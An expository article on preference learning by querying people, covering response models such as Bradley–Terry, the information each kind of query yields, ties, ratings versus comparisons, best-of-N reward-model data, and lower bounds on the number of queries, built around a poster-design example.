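# Learning preferences by asking questions when only a person can judge the result

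## An objective that only a person can evaluate

Most optimisation starts from a formula. An engineer who wants a lighter bridge can write a formula for its weight, and a computer can calculate it for thousands of designs and keep the lightest. Some objectives have no such formula, such as how much someone likes a picture, how clearly they hear speech through a hearing aid, or which of two stories they would rather read. A computer can find these things out only by presenting something to the person and asking. Researchers in preference learning and preference-based optimisation study which questions to ask, what to conclude from each answer, and how much they can learn from a small number of answers, since people get tired of answering.

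For example, a program draws a poster, and ten sliders control features such as the size of the title, the brightness of the background and the spacing of the lines. Each slider has ten positions. The poster's client knows on sight how much she likes any version of it. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2025) gives the number of combinations for the same case in photo editing, where ten parameters at ten levels each make $10^{10}$. At one second per poster, without a break, the client would need about 317 years to see them all.

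The client can judge a poster in front of her, but she also can't skip the search by describing the one she wants. Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020) observe in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* that people usually don't know what they prefer in such a space until they have explored it. McCourt and Dewancker (2019) encountered this problem in *Sampling Humans for Optimizing Preferences in Coloring Artwork*, when they had people choose between colourings of an abstract fractal, also a ten-dimensional space. Their testers asked things like "What colors are available?"

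### The formal set-up

Let $X$ be the set of candidates, here the $10^{10}$ posters that the program can draw. A candidate $x = (x_1, \dots, x_{10})$ is one setting of the ten sliders. *Computational Design with Crowds* (Koyama and Igarashi, 2018), which includes posters among its cases, uses continuous sliders, so $X = [0,1]^n$ for $n$ sliders. The choice between discrete and continuous sliders makes little difference.

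The latent utility is a function $f: X \to \mathbb{R}$ that gives each candidate its value for the client, so $f(x) > f(y)$ means that she likes $x$ better than $y$. It is latent because we can observe only her answers. A query is one question to her about one or more candidates, such as what mark out of ten she would give a poster or which poster in a gallery is best. A query that asks which of two candidates is better is called a comparison. A response model is an assumed rule that gives the probability of each possible answer to a query, given $f$. The query budget $T$ is the number of queries she is willing to answer.

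At each step $t$, the program chooses a query $q_t$, the client gives an answer $a_t$, and the program adds the pair $(q_t, a_t)$ to its record. After $T$ steps it must produce an output. A querying method therefore consists of two rules, one that turns the record so far into the next query and one that turns the final record into an output. The client's answers are the scarce resource, and computing time is treated as unlimited or nearly so. Computer scientists would call the client an oracle, a component that the algorithm can query a limited number of times but cannot inspect. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) proposed a similar complexity model in which a human is part of the computation.

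$T$ is limited by how many evaluations a person can do. Koyama and colleagues give 10,000 subjective evaluations as an example of what no user could feasibly do, though a computer could do that many easily. Even 10,000 posters would be one millionth of $X$. A fixed $T$ is a simplification. McCourt and Dewancker set one in advance, and some testers felt finished partway through while others wanted to continue after the last question.

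The set-up usually comes with three assumptions, each of which real people can violate. The first is that $f$ has some regularity. Koyama and Igarashi assume that it is smooth, so a small movement of a slider only slightly changes how much the client likes the result. If $f$ could take any value anywhere, we could learn nothing from her answers about a hundred posters about how much she would like the rest. The second is that $f$ stays the same throughout the questioning. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (written in 2022, published in 2026), Ou, Mayer and colleagues object that people may change their objective partway through, whereas the standard methods look for one fixed choice function. The third, which most methods make, is that the client always has a preference to report. Of the nine optimisers that Ou and colleagues tabulate, one allows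 for ties and none allows for a person who cannot decide.

### What "no machine can compute it" means

The claim that no machine can compute $f$ is false if taken literally, because $X$ is finite and a table with $10^{10}$ rows, one rounded value per poster, would be enough. But nobody has that table. The obstacle is missing information, unlike in the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no program can solve whatever data it has. The poster program can lack this information for quite different reasons.

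One possibility is that the client's judgement defines $f$. A poster has a high value because she likes it when she sees it. She might press the wrong button, but no instrument could show that she was mistaken about liking it. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002), a survey of methods that optimise by human judgement, gives hearing-aid fitting as an example. Technicians traditionally adjust the device to a chart of how well the patient hears pure tones or bands of noise. The chart is a proxy for how speech or music sounds through the device, which only the wearer can judge.

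In other cases there is a fact apart from anyone's liking, but nobody knows how to write it down. Koyama and Igarashi describe a computer model of a face with 53 parameters. Most settings produce a broken face, and the valid expressions occupy a small part of the space. People can see at a glance which of two faces looks more natural, so the researchers had crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) compare them. The workers' answers are evidence about something other than their own taste, arguably about what human faces can do, so a worker can get it wrong. A good enough formula could make the workers unnecessary. Designers have written down parts of such formulas, such as rules about alignment and white space. Takagi describes a system for posters in which the user said how far each of twelve impression words should apply, and a program scored layouts against those ratings using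 rules taken from professional designers. Such rules work in narrow domains and need careful tuning.

Takagi also lists filters for medical scans, reasoning that only the doctor who reads the scan can evaluate the picture. This example seems to fit only partly, because the filter is meant to help the doctor find disease, and the doctor could be wrong about whether it does.

A machine can predict some objectives, but only after people have answered questions. Li and colleagues stored preference models from earlier users who had tuned photographs towards a theme such as "warm", and used the models to choose what to show new users with the same theme. The new users reached a look they were happy with after 5.86 rounds on average, against 9.54 without the stored models. So the program had some useful information about a new person's $f$ before she had answered anything, but it came from earlier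 users' answers. "No machine can compute it" is therefore true at the start and becomes less true as answers accumulate.

These readings overlap, since the client's liking can fully determine $f$ and still be partly predictable from what other clients liked. They differ on who is wrong when a model and a person disagree. If a model predicts that the client will love a poster and she dislikes it when she sees it, the model is wrong, but if a model and a crowd worker disagree about a distorted face, either could be wrong. The distinction matters rather little for the number of questions needed, which depends on what the program knows at the start and how much each answer adds. Stored answers from other people count as knowledge at the start.

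### Problems that look similar

Some functions are slow to evaluate but don't need a person to judge the result. Someone tuning the settings of a neural network may wait days for each trial, but the trial returns a number that anyone can roughly reproduce. Bayesian optimisation developed around problems like this. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to pick the next one. González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, distinguish such problems from those where the function can't be accessed directly and only comparisons are available. The practical difference is large because more money buys more machines to run trials in parallel, but there is only one client. The judgments she can reliably give are also relative. Koyama and Igarashi remark that a score for a design, from someone who has seen no alternatives, should be almost random.

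Tasks with an automatic checker are further away still. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof line by line, and a test suite can run a program and compare its output with the right one. Koyama and Igarashi give physical examples under the name of functional criteria: researchers have formulated how well a paper aeroplane flies and how firmly a 3D-printed connector grips, and computers optimise both without anybody's opinion. Finding a good candidate may be extremely hard in such tasks, but recognising one is cheap, so a computer can try a million overnight. With the poster, recognition is the expensive step. (Parts of the poster problem do have a checker. A program can reject every layout in which the text runs off the page, and it should, because this makes $X$ smaller at no cost to the client.)

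A system can also learn preferences by watching people without asking them anything. A recommender system uses what people click on, how long they linger and what they skip. Economists call preferences inferred from actual choices *revealed* and those that people report *stated*, and *The Human at the Console*, a chapter of the online book *An Unverifiable World*, stresses how often the two disagree. Watching has the serious advantage of requiring no effort from the person. But the watcher does not control which candidates the person sees, and behaviour can be interpreted in several ways, which Ou and colleagues give as a reason to measure opinions as well. A client who lingers over a poster may love it or may be struggling with the small print. Asking would settle which, though the wording of the question and the options offered can shape the answer. A/B tests fall between watching and asking,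 because the company chooses the candidates but asks no questions. It shows two versions of a page to different visitors and counts what they do. González and colleagues include such tests among the uses of their method.

### Finding the best candidate, or learning the function

The person who runs the loop could want either of two things. The first is a single very good candidate, a poster $\hat{x}$ whose value is close to that of the best poster $x^*$. The natural measure of failure is then the gap $f(x^*) - f(\hat{x})$. If the only data are error-free comparisons, this gap has no fixed scale, because $f$ and $f^3$ would produce the same answers, so a safer measure is the share of $X$ that the client would prefer to $\hat{x}$. The second is an estimate $\hat{f}$ good enough to judge candidates that the client has never seen. The measure of failure might then be how often $\hat{f}$ puts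 a new pair of posters in the wrong order.

*The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) describes both aims in the literature on preference elicitation, which means interactively gathering information about what a user prefers. Some methods try to learn a full preference model, while others stop once they can make a near-optimal recommendation. The full model is useful when the favourite turns out to be unavailable. Suppose a sponsor insists on a large logo, which rules out the client's chosen poster. With only $\hat{x}$, a program has to start asking again, but with a good $\hat{f}$ it can look up the next best.

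A sufficiently good estimate also delivers a good candidate. If $\hat{f}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ on every poster, and $\hat{x}$ is the poster that $\hat{f}$ ranks highest, then

$$f(\hat{x}) \ge \hat{f}(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \ge \hat{f}(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge f(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The reverse doesn't hold, because knowing which poster is best tells you almost nothing about how two mediocre ones compare. The condition "on every poster" matters because an estimate that is accurate on all but one poster in ten thousand may still be badly off on a million posters, and a search for the highest $\hat{f}$ will tend to land on one that the estimate overrates. An estimate can therefore be accurate on typical new posters but still unreliable for finding the best one.

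Koyama and Igarashi pursued both aims in correcting the colour of photographs with six sliders. To estimate $f$, they paid about four dollars for 2,000 comparisons, split into 200 jobs of ten, and used the result to colour the sliders so that a designer could see which way to move them for a better result. To find one good setting, they ran fifteen rounds, in each of which seven crowd workers moved a single slider to the position they thought best, for a total of 105 slider settings and $5.25. The counts are not directly comparable, because a slider setting gives more information than a choice between two pictures. Still, they fit the expectation that the number of questions needed to estimate $f$ everywhere grows exponentially with the number of sliders, while a search can ask most of its questions near the maximum.

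### Where the problem comes from

Several fields arrived at this problem separately. Takagi dates interactive evolution, in which a person replaces the formula that scores candidates in an evolutionary algorithm, to 1986, when the biologist Richard Dawkins published a program that bred insect-like line drawings from the ones its user picked. Takagi's survey covers about 250 papers, most of them from the 1990s. Economists and statisticians came to the problem through measurement and decision-making. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, Dennis Lindley a measure of the information in an experiment in 1956, and Ronald Howard a theory of what information is worth in 1966. Computer scientists studied preference elicitation for recommender systems and for combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles of goods and there are too many bundles to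 price one by one. In 2007 Eric Brochu and colleagues combined preference learning with Bayesian optimisation, an approach that Koyama, González and Li follow. Reward learning in AI took its present form in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts human judgements, and then trained a system to score well on it. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models that summarise text in 2020, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022. An Unverifiable World cites InstructGPT's best-known result, that people preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Reward learning needs the function that scores results because a language model keeps producing text that nobody has judged yet, whereas a user of Dawkins's program could stop at one pleasing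 insect. Value learning, the attempt to have AI systems learn what people value from evidence, needs the function too.

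## How much one answer reveals

A program learns about the function $f$ only from the client's answers, whether the goal is to find one good poster or to learn all of $f$. Each answer rules out some possible functions, and how many depends on the kind of question. The table gives the information from each kind of question in bits, assuming that the client never makes a mistake. One bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A question with $k$ possible answers yields at most $\log_2 k$ bits, and it yields that much when all $k$ answers are equally likely.

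| Query | What an error-free answer establishes | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rating out of ten | $f(x)$ lies in one of ten bands | 3.3 |
| Comparison | $f(x) > f(y)$ | 1 |
| Best of ten | One poster beats the other nine, whose order stays unknown | 3.3 |
| Full ranking of ten | The order of all 45 pairs | 21.8 |
| Critique ("the title is too big") | The best position of one slider lies below the present one | 1 |
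| Free-text explanation | Whatever the program can make of the words | No fixed limit |

How much effort each answer takes depends on whether the client finds it harder to look at the options or to decide between them. Someone who has to read ten stories anyway gives 3.3 bits by naming the best and 21.8 by ranking them all, so a ranking is worth asking for if the sorting is easy. Sorting gets hard quite soon as the list grows. In Krol and McCormack's *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, an artist made 1,500 comparisons to rank 100 abstract line drawings, choosing a winner or a draw each time. A rating gives the most bits per item viewed (3.3, against 0.5 for a comparison), but this count assumes no mistakes, and people seem to make more of them with ratings.

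A critique shows which way to move the slider, but not how much the client likes the poster. It makes sense only if $f$ has a single peak along that slider, with one best title size and worse ones on either side. Medlar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences*, set a parameter at random, ask whether it is too high or too low, and treat each reply as a one-sided interval for the best position. They assume that this position is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, so the chance of hearing "too high" at position $p$ is $\Phi((p-\mu)/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They estimate $\mu$ as the value that makes the replies most probable. In one study, 31 people judged 310 photographs that software had redrawn in the style of a mosaic. The software's style setting ran from $10^8$ to $10^{11}$, and the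 estimated best value was $10^{9.55}$, significantly below the developer's choice of $10^{10}$.

To compare effort, Medlar and colleagues also showed 60 people a jar of 568 jelly beans and asked each for a critique (whether the jar held more or fewer beans than a random number), then for a free estimate. Of these people, 47 found the critique less demanding. The two methods gave similar averages (455 and 466, both well short of the truth), but the confidence interval from the critiques was about 1.3 times as wide. Since such intervals shrink with the square root of the number of answers, it would take around 1.7 times as many critiques to match the precision of the estimates, which seems worthwhile if critiques are much easier to give.

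A free-text explanation can cover far more of $X$ than any other kind of answer. Krol and McCormack give the example of a user who writes that images consisting mostly of dark blobs must rank lower. This sentence settles every pair in which exactly one image fits that description. However, there is no standard formula for the probability that a person with a given $f$ would write a given sentence. Krol and McCormack instead pass the text to a vision-language model, which takes images and words as input, and use it to compare the images in each pair. Any misreading by the model then causes errors in the estimate of $f$.

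### From utility to answers

Real clients contradict themselves, so a program needs a response model. The most common one for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the client picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(x) - f(y))}}.$$

The odds of her picking $x$ over $y$ are $e^{f(x)-f(y)}$ to 1. If she likes both equally, she has a 50% chance of picking either one. A gap of 1 between $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ gives a 73% chance that she picks the better poster, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

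The probit model comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published it in 1927. He supposed that a person perceives the gap between two things with a normally distributed error, of standard deviation $\sigma$, and picks whichever seems better at that moment. This gives

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x) - f(y)}{\sigma}\right).$$

The Bradley–Terry model has the same interpretation with a different error. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that if we add an independent error from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) to each candidate's utility, the chance that $x$ comes out ahead is given by the logistic formula above. The two models give similar probabilities when the candidates are close in utility, but different ones when the gap is large. If both give the better poster a 75% chance at some gap, then at five times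 that gap the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the client will pick the worse poster about once in 240 comparisons, and the probit model about once in 2,700. So if she presses the wrong button on an obvious pair, the mistake distorts a probit estimate more than a Bradley–Terry one.

For a choice of the best from a set $S$, the Bradley–Terry model extends to

$$P(x \text{ is best in } S) = \frac{e^{f(x)}}{\sum_{z \in S} e^{f(z)}},$$

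and the Plackett–Luce model treats a full ranking as a series of such choices, first the best, then the best of the rest, and so on. This assumes that adding a candidate never changes the relative odds of the others, which is doubtful when two candidates are near-copies. Suppose the client picks a red poster and a blue one equally often. If we add a second red poster that differs by one pixel, the formula gives each poster a third, so the blue one drops from a half to a third. She would presumably go on choosing blue about half the time.

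### What comparisons leave open

Only the difference $f(x) - f(y)$ appears in the comparison formulas, so adding 5 to the value of every poster changes nothing. Comparisons can show that the client prefers $x$ to $y$, but not whether she likes either. Researchers fix the missing constant by convention, for instance by making the values sum to zero.

The answers don't determine the scale of $f$ either. In the probit model, doubling both $f$ and $\sigma$ leaves every probability the same. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), which treats both models as cases of one general form, assumes that $\sigma$ is known, and the Bradley–Terry formula above sets the noise scale to 1. The unit of $f$ is therefore the noise in the client's answers. If two clients feel equally strongly about posters but one is distracted, the careful client's function will have larger gaps between posters.

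If the answers contain no noise, we have no unit for measuring value and learn only the order. For example, if one poster wins every comparison, raising its value always makes the record more probable, so no finite value fits best. Fang and colleagues cite a condition that Ford proved in 1957: finite best-fitting values exist only if, however we split the candidates into two groups, each group contains a candidate that has beaten one from the other. A client's answers can't meet this condition if they all fit one ranking. The method therefore needs some inconsistent answers to assign values, unless the statistician adds a prior. With a prior, the size of the gaps between values partly reflects the prior.

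Comparisons must also link the candidates to each other. If the client compares concert posters only with concert posters and film posters only with film posters, we learn two separate scales. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes the same risk for reward models trained only on comparisons within a domain, such as poems with poems.

All of this assumes that a single function can explain the answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a Bradley–Terry function can do so exactly when the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of candidates. For example, if the client picks $x$ over $y$ 75% of the time and $y$ over $z$ 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so she must pick $x$ over $z$ at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If she does so only 75% of the time, no choice of $f$ fits exactly. Circular preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors, fit much worse. The model describes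 the 4,950 pairs among 100 posters with only 99 free numbers, which limits the preferences it can fit but also lets a program predict pairs that nobody has compared. Passing this test doesn't prove that the client's judgement is sound, because a steady bias towards familiar formats would also pass.

### When the link function is unknown

The link function is the curve that turns a gap in utility into a probability, logistic in one model and normal in the other. Researchers mostly choose these curves for convenience. If we know only that the client picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Psi(f(x)-f(y))$, where $\Psi$ is some increasing function with $\Psi(0) = \tfrac12$, then a 90% preference does not determine the gap. The gap would be 2.2 units with the logistic curve and 1.3 with the normal one. If the client presses a random button one time in five, the probability cannot exceed 90%, however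 large the gap.

Most algorithms need the link to calculate how probable the answers are under each candidate function. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) avoids this need by estimating only which of two versions of a system people prefer, not by how much. This is enough to decide in which direction to adjust the system.

With enough data, the program can learn more than that. If the client picks $x$ over $y$ exactly as often as she picks $z$ over $w$, then the two gaps in value are equal, whatever $\Psi$ is. When the candidates' values are closely spaced, enough of these equalities determine $f$ up to shift and scale, and then $\Psi$ as well. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) takes this approach to training language models. It treats preference data as a single-index model, an econometrics term for a model in which the outcome depends on everything else through one number (here the difference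 in value), and the function linking that number to the outcome is unknown. The program can detect equal gaps only by comparing frequencies. One answer per pair doesn't give a frequency, so the program has to ask about each pair repeatedly or pool pairs that it assumes are alike.

### Bits in a noisy answer

Suppose the program has no idea whether the client prefers $x$ or $y$, and that she answers in line with $f$ with probability $p$. Before she answers, the program is missing 1 bit. If she picks $x$, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $p$ that $x$ really is better, because the two possibilities started out equal. The uncertainty that remains is the entropy

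$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

and it is the same if she picks $y$. The answer has therefore supplied $1 - H(p)$ bits.

A person who is right 90% of the time gives about 0.53 bits per answer, one who is right 80% of the time about 0.28, and one who is right 75% of the time about 0.19. The first few errors lose the most information, so being wrong one time in ten removes nearly half of the one bit that a perfectly reliable answer would give. At 75%, it takes more than five answers to get as much information as one answer from someone who is always right.

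These figures assume that the program was undecided before it asked. If it already gave $x$ a probability $q$ of being better, it expects to hear "$x$" with probability $a = qp + (1-q)(1-p)$, and the average gain is $H(a) - H(p)$. With $q$ and $p$ both at 0.9, the gain is 0.21 bits instead of 0.53. An undecided program is different from an undecided client. If the client likes two posters equally, her pick is random and gives no information about which is better.

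The accuracy $p$ also varies widely between tasks. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave crowd workers pairs of items with known answers. The workers were wrong 6% of the time when judging which of two circles filled more of its box, and 40% of the time when judging which of two paragraphs had more spelling mistakes. With these average error rates, the formula gives about 0.67 bits for a comparison of circles and about 0.03 for a comparison of paragraphs, so one answer about circles reveals more than twenty times as much as one about spelling.

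### Ties

A client who has to choose between two posters that she likes equally will pick one anyway, and the program will record this as a preference. Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 adds a third answer, "about the same". McCourt and Dewancker used it for their coloured fractals. It has a tie parameter $\beta \ge 1$, and in its basic form the probability of a clear win for $x$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{f(x)}}{e^{f(x)} + \beta e^{f(y)}}.$$

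Swapping $x$ and $y$ in the formula gives the probability that $y$ wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. In this model, the client perceives the gap with some error, as before, and reports a preference only if the perceived gap is larger than $\ln \beta$. When $\beta = 1$, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally good candidates tie with probability $(\beta - 1)/(\beta + 1)$, so McCourt and Dewancker's setting of $\beta = 1.1$ implies that people report a tie between such candidates only about 5% of the time, which seems low. With $\beta = 3$, they would do so half the time.

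Under a simpler rule with no randomness, the answer is a tie whenever $|f(x) - f(y)| \le \varepsilon$. McCourt and Dewancker simulated a person who follows this rule, with a known test function in place of the person's liking. When $\varepsilon$ was large, the search stalled because too many answers were ties. When $\varepsilon$ was below 0.1, the search made progress, but the smallest value did not consistently do better than slightly larger ones.

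An error-free comparison gives only the order of two posters, but an error-free tie limits how much they can differ in value. The smallest difference that the client bothers to report, $\varepsilon$, can therefore serve as a unit. This works only if "about the same" means that she finds the posters equally good. If she also presses it when she is tired or can't decide, the program will infer that two very different posters are close in value.

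### Comparisons or ratings

The main complaint about ratings is that people use the scale inconsistently. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports that even after careful training, scales differ between participants, and for the same participant on different days. A client who gives the first poster a 7 may not have suitable scores left for the next four, which are all a bit better. Even thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings have this problem, because raters differ in how good something must be to get a thumbs-up. Comparisons avoid it because they don't require a scale.

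Ratings don't necessarily contain more information than comparisons, even though anyone can turn ratings into comparisons by checking which number is higher and nobody can do the reverse. Shah and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, each with 100 workers, who either scored items or compared them. When the researchers converted the scores into comparisons, the results had more errors than the direct comparisons in all seven tasks. The error rates were 18% against 6% for the circles, and 46% against 17% for distances between cities. This is apparently because people who compare two things don't first score each one in their heads.

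The evidence is weaker for matters of taste. Two of the seven tasks, rating advertising taglines and judging the relevance of search results, had no correct answers, so Shah and colleagues counted disagreements between workers instead. The gaps were small (31% against 29%, and 27% against 22%), and some of the disagreement about taglines presumably reflects real differences in taste.

Comparisons were also faster in every task. For the city distances, the median time was 84 seconds, against 305 for the alternative. Part of the difference may be due to the design, since the comparison version presented the same items in pairs and so probably required about half as many answers. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), where people judged how human-like computer-generated gestures looked, participants finished each page about 6 seconds faster when comparing. The advantage disappears when participants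 must compare every pair, which takes $N(N-1)/2$ questions for $N$ items. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) required this, and comparing took the most time overall, although each question was quick. But when participants saw the rankings their own answers had produced, they clearly preferred the one from comparisons.

One argument against comparisons is that each has only two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit of information and mostly loses the strength of the preference. Suppose the client adores one poster and barely tolerates two others. If her answers are consistent, comparisons reveal the order of the three but not the large gap between the first and the rest. Noise helps a little, because she will sometimes reverse her choice between two posters she likes about equally, which suggests that the gap is small. But once a gap is large enough that she never reverses her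 choice, making it larger doesn't change her answers. *ResponseRank* tries to recover the strength of preferences by using more information than the choices alone. Some proofs also show that comparisons can match numerical scores at estimating $f$ when the noise in the comparisons is low enough.

An overall comparison also doesn't show why a person chose one option. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, give an example with two driving policies, one tuned for comfort and the other for speed. 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy, yet a majority prefers a random mixture of the two to either policy alone. The 60% figure doesn't indicate this, but separate questions about comfort and speed do, because each policy does badly on one criterion and the mixture is acceptable on both. Each added criterion requires another question.

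A program can use both kinds of query. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, consider how to pick the best few candidates from a large pool with a limited budget. Early comparisons are often wasted, because the pair may be the two worst candidates. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings separate the good from the bad with less effort, and comparisons can then settle the order near the top. An answer can also change the estimates of candidates that weren't in the question. If the client prefers A to B, C to D, and then B to C, the last answer raises the estimate of A and lowers that of D, and a later rating of B affects all four. Ratings contain information about the average level of all the candidates, which comparisons don't. A program that chooses queries only to reduce its uncertainty about each $f(x)$ will therefore favour ratings, even though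 knowing the average level doesn't help it choose between candidates. Goldberger and Rudi admit that they initially made this mistake.

### What best-of-N data teaches a reward model

People who train reward models often generate $N$ responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with a rejected response as if the two had been in a comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which function a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs, assuming that the judge always picks the truly best response. In the simplest version, the rejected response is a fresh random draw from the same source. Let $F(x)$ be the share of the source's responses that are no better than $x$. When each response is a tiny share of the total, their result comes to approximately

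$$r(x) = (N-1)\ln F(x) + \text{constant}.$$

The learned function $r$ puts responses in the same order as $f$, but for a given $N$, the gap between two responses depends only on how each ranks within the source, so it doesn't measure how strongly the judge prefers one to the other. If 90% of responses are no better than $x$ and 45% are no better than $y$, the learned gap is $(N-1)\ln 2$, which is 0.7 for $N=2$ and 10.4 for $N=16$.

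In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same batch as the chosen one, so the chosen one is always better. This is the noise-free case again, so the best-fitting gaps are infinite unless the trainer caps them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with a cap, the result approaches the simple version as $N$ grows.

A larger $N$ widens the learned gaps, so only a larger estimation error can put a pair in the wrong order. But nearly all the chosen responses then come from the very top, and the data contain few comparisons between middling responses. In a simulation, larger $N$ did better with few pairs, but $N=2$ did at least as well with 8,192 pairs or more. With real prompts and a language model's responses, 2,048 pairs at $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at $N=2$. The source of the responses also matters, because adding responses that fall between two others widens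 the learned gap between them. On a safety dataset, a source with more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while one with more high-scoring responses reduced it considerably.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when human labels are scarce. Whether this is good advice depends on how hard it is for a person to pick the best of $N$, which their experiments didn't measure because they used an existing reward model to choose. A knockout tournament among $N$ responses takes $N-1$ comparisons, not the maximum of $\log_2 N$ they give, which is the number of rounds. With 16 responses, that is 15 comparisons over four rounds, so 2,048 picks would take 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the $N=2$ data that gave the same accuracy. The recommendation makes sense for pictures, if a person can spot the best of 16 at a glance. For long texts that someone has to compare two at a time, $N=2$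 probably takes less work.

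## How many questions are needed at the least

After $k$ yes/no questions, a program has one of at most $2^k$ possible records of answers. Its output depends only on that record, so it can produce at most $2^k$ different outputs. If any of $N$ outputs might turn out to be the right one, then $2^k$ must be at least $N$, which gives the counting bound

$$k \ge \log_2 N.$$

Identifying one of 20 posters takes at least five yes-or-no questions, since four answers can form only 16 different records. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't lower this bound, because $k$ questions still produce a string of $k$ yeses and noes. Questions with $r > 2$ possible answers lower the bound to $\log_r N$ for $N$ posters. Mistakes raise it, since an unreliable yes-or-no answer supplies less than one bit.

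The counting bound holds even if the program can ask any yes/no question. If the client could answer "Is your favourite among these ten?", the program could halve the remaining posters each time and find her favourite among 20 in five questions. But to answer the first question, she would have to look at all 20 and work out her favourite herself, so the program would contribute nothing. If she can only compare two posters at a time, the minimum is much higher.

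### Finding the best when any taste is possible

Suppose the client might rank the posters in any order, and she compares them without error. Finding her favourite among $N$ posters then takes $N-1$ comparisons. A poster that has never lost could still be the best, so the program can't stop until every poster but one has lost. Each comparison has only one loser, so with 20 posters the program needs 19 comparisons, nearly four times the counting bound. No choice of pairs reduces this.

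Counting gives a much tighter bound for ranking than for finding the best poster. There are $20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways to order 20 posters, and $\log_2 20!$ is 61.1, so a full ranking takes at least 62 comparisons. A sorting method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 never needs more than 62. The bound is accurate because a ranking program can usually find a pair that splits the remaining orders roughly in half. A program looking for the best poster eliminates only one candidate per comparison, whichever pairs it chooses. Best-of-ten questions eliminate nine at a time, which divides the number of questions by about nine, but that number still grows in proportion to the number of posters.

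Thirty sliders with ten settings each give $10^{30}$ possible posters. Naming one takes about 100 bits, or thirty digits that the client could read out in under a minute. Finding the best without any assumptions takes $10^{30} - 1$ comparisons, or about $3 \times 10^{22}$ years at one per second. The difference arises entirely because she can recognise a good poster but can't name its settings.

The program needs far fewer questions if it only has to find a good poster, not the best one. Suppose it picks 459 posters at random and finds the best of them with 458 comparisons. The chance that none of the 459 is in the client's top 1% is $0.99^{459}$, or just under 1%. This holds for any taste and any number of sliders. However, the top 1% of $10^{30}$ posters is still $10^{28}$ posters, and nearly all of them may be poor if good ones are rare, as natural expressions are in the face model with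 53 parameters.

### Smooth tastes

The usual way to do better is to assume that similar posters have similar values. Suppose each of the ten sliders runs continuously from 0 to 1, and the distance between two posters is the largest difference on any one slider. Suppose also that $f$ has a slope of at most 1, so $|f(x) - f(y)|$ is never more than the distance between $x$ and $y$. The program must find a poster whose value is within 0.1 of the best, and we can even let the client report exact values of $f$.

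Five positions per slider (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) are enough, because every setting lies within 0.1 of one of them. They give a grid of $5^{10}$ posters, or 9,765,625, and the best of these is within 0.1 of the best overall. No method can do noticeably better in the worst case. The space divides into $5^{10}$ cubes with sides of 0.2, and the client might give the value 0 to every poster she sees. If the program has shown her no poster from two of the cubes, her function could have a pyramid of height 0.1 in either one and be flat everywhere else. Her answers would be the same in both cases, so whatever the program outputs may fall short of the best by 0.1. If she answers comparisons instead, each question covers two posters, so the program still needs at least half as many questions.

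At one evaluation per second this takes 113 days, compared with 317 years for all $10^{10}$ posters. In general, the number of evaluations is $(1/2\varepsilon)^d$ for $d$ sliders and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$. With ten sliders, halving the error multiplies this number by 1,024, and moving to thirty sliders raises it to about $9 \times 10^{20}$. Richard Bellman called this kind of growth the curse of dimensionality. Smoothness of this sort therefore makes the search far shorter, but it still requires more evaluations than a person can make.

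### Monotone tastes

Sometimes we know that the utility is monotone, meaning that improving one objective, with the others unchanged, never makes the outcome worse. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, study this case and describe each policy for allocating donor hearts by six objectives, such as the life years gained per heart and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list. If one policy could maximise all the objectives at once, monotonicity would be enough to choose it. They therefore consider outcomes on the part of the unit sphere where all $d$ objectives are at least zero, so gaining on one objective means giving up something on another.

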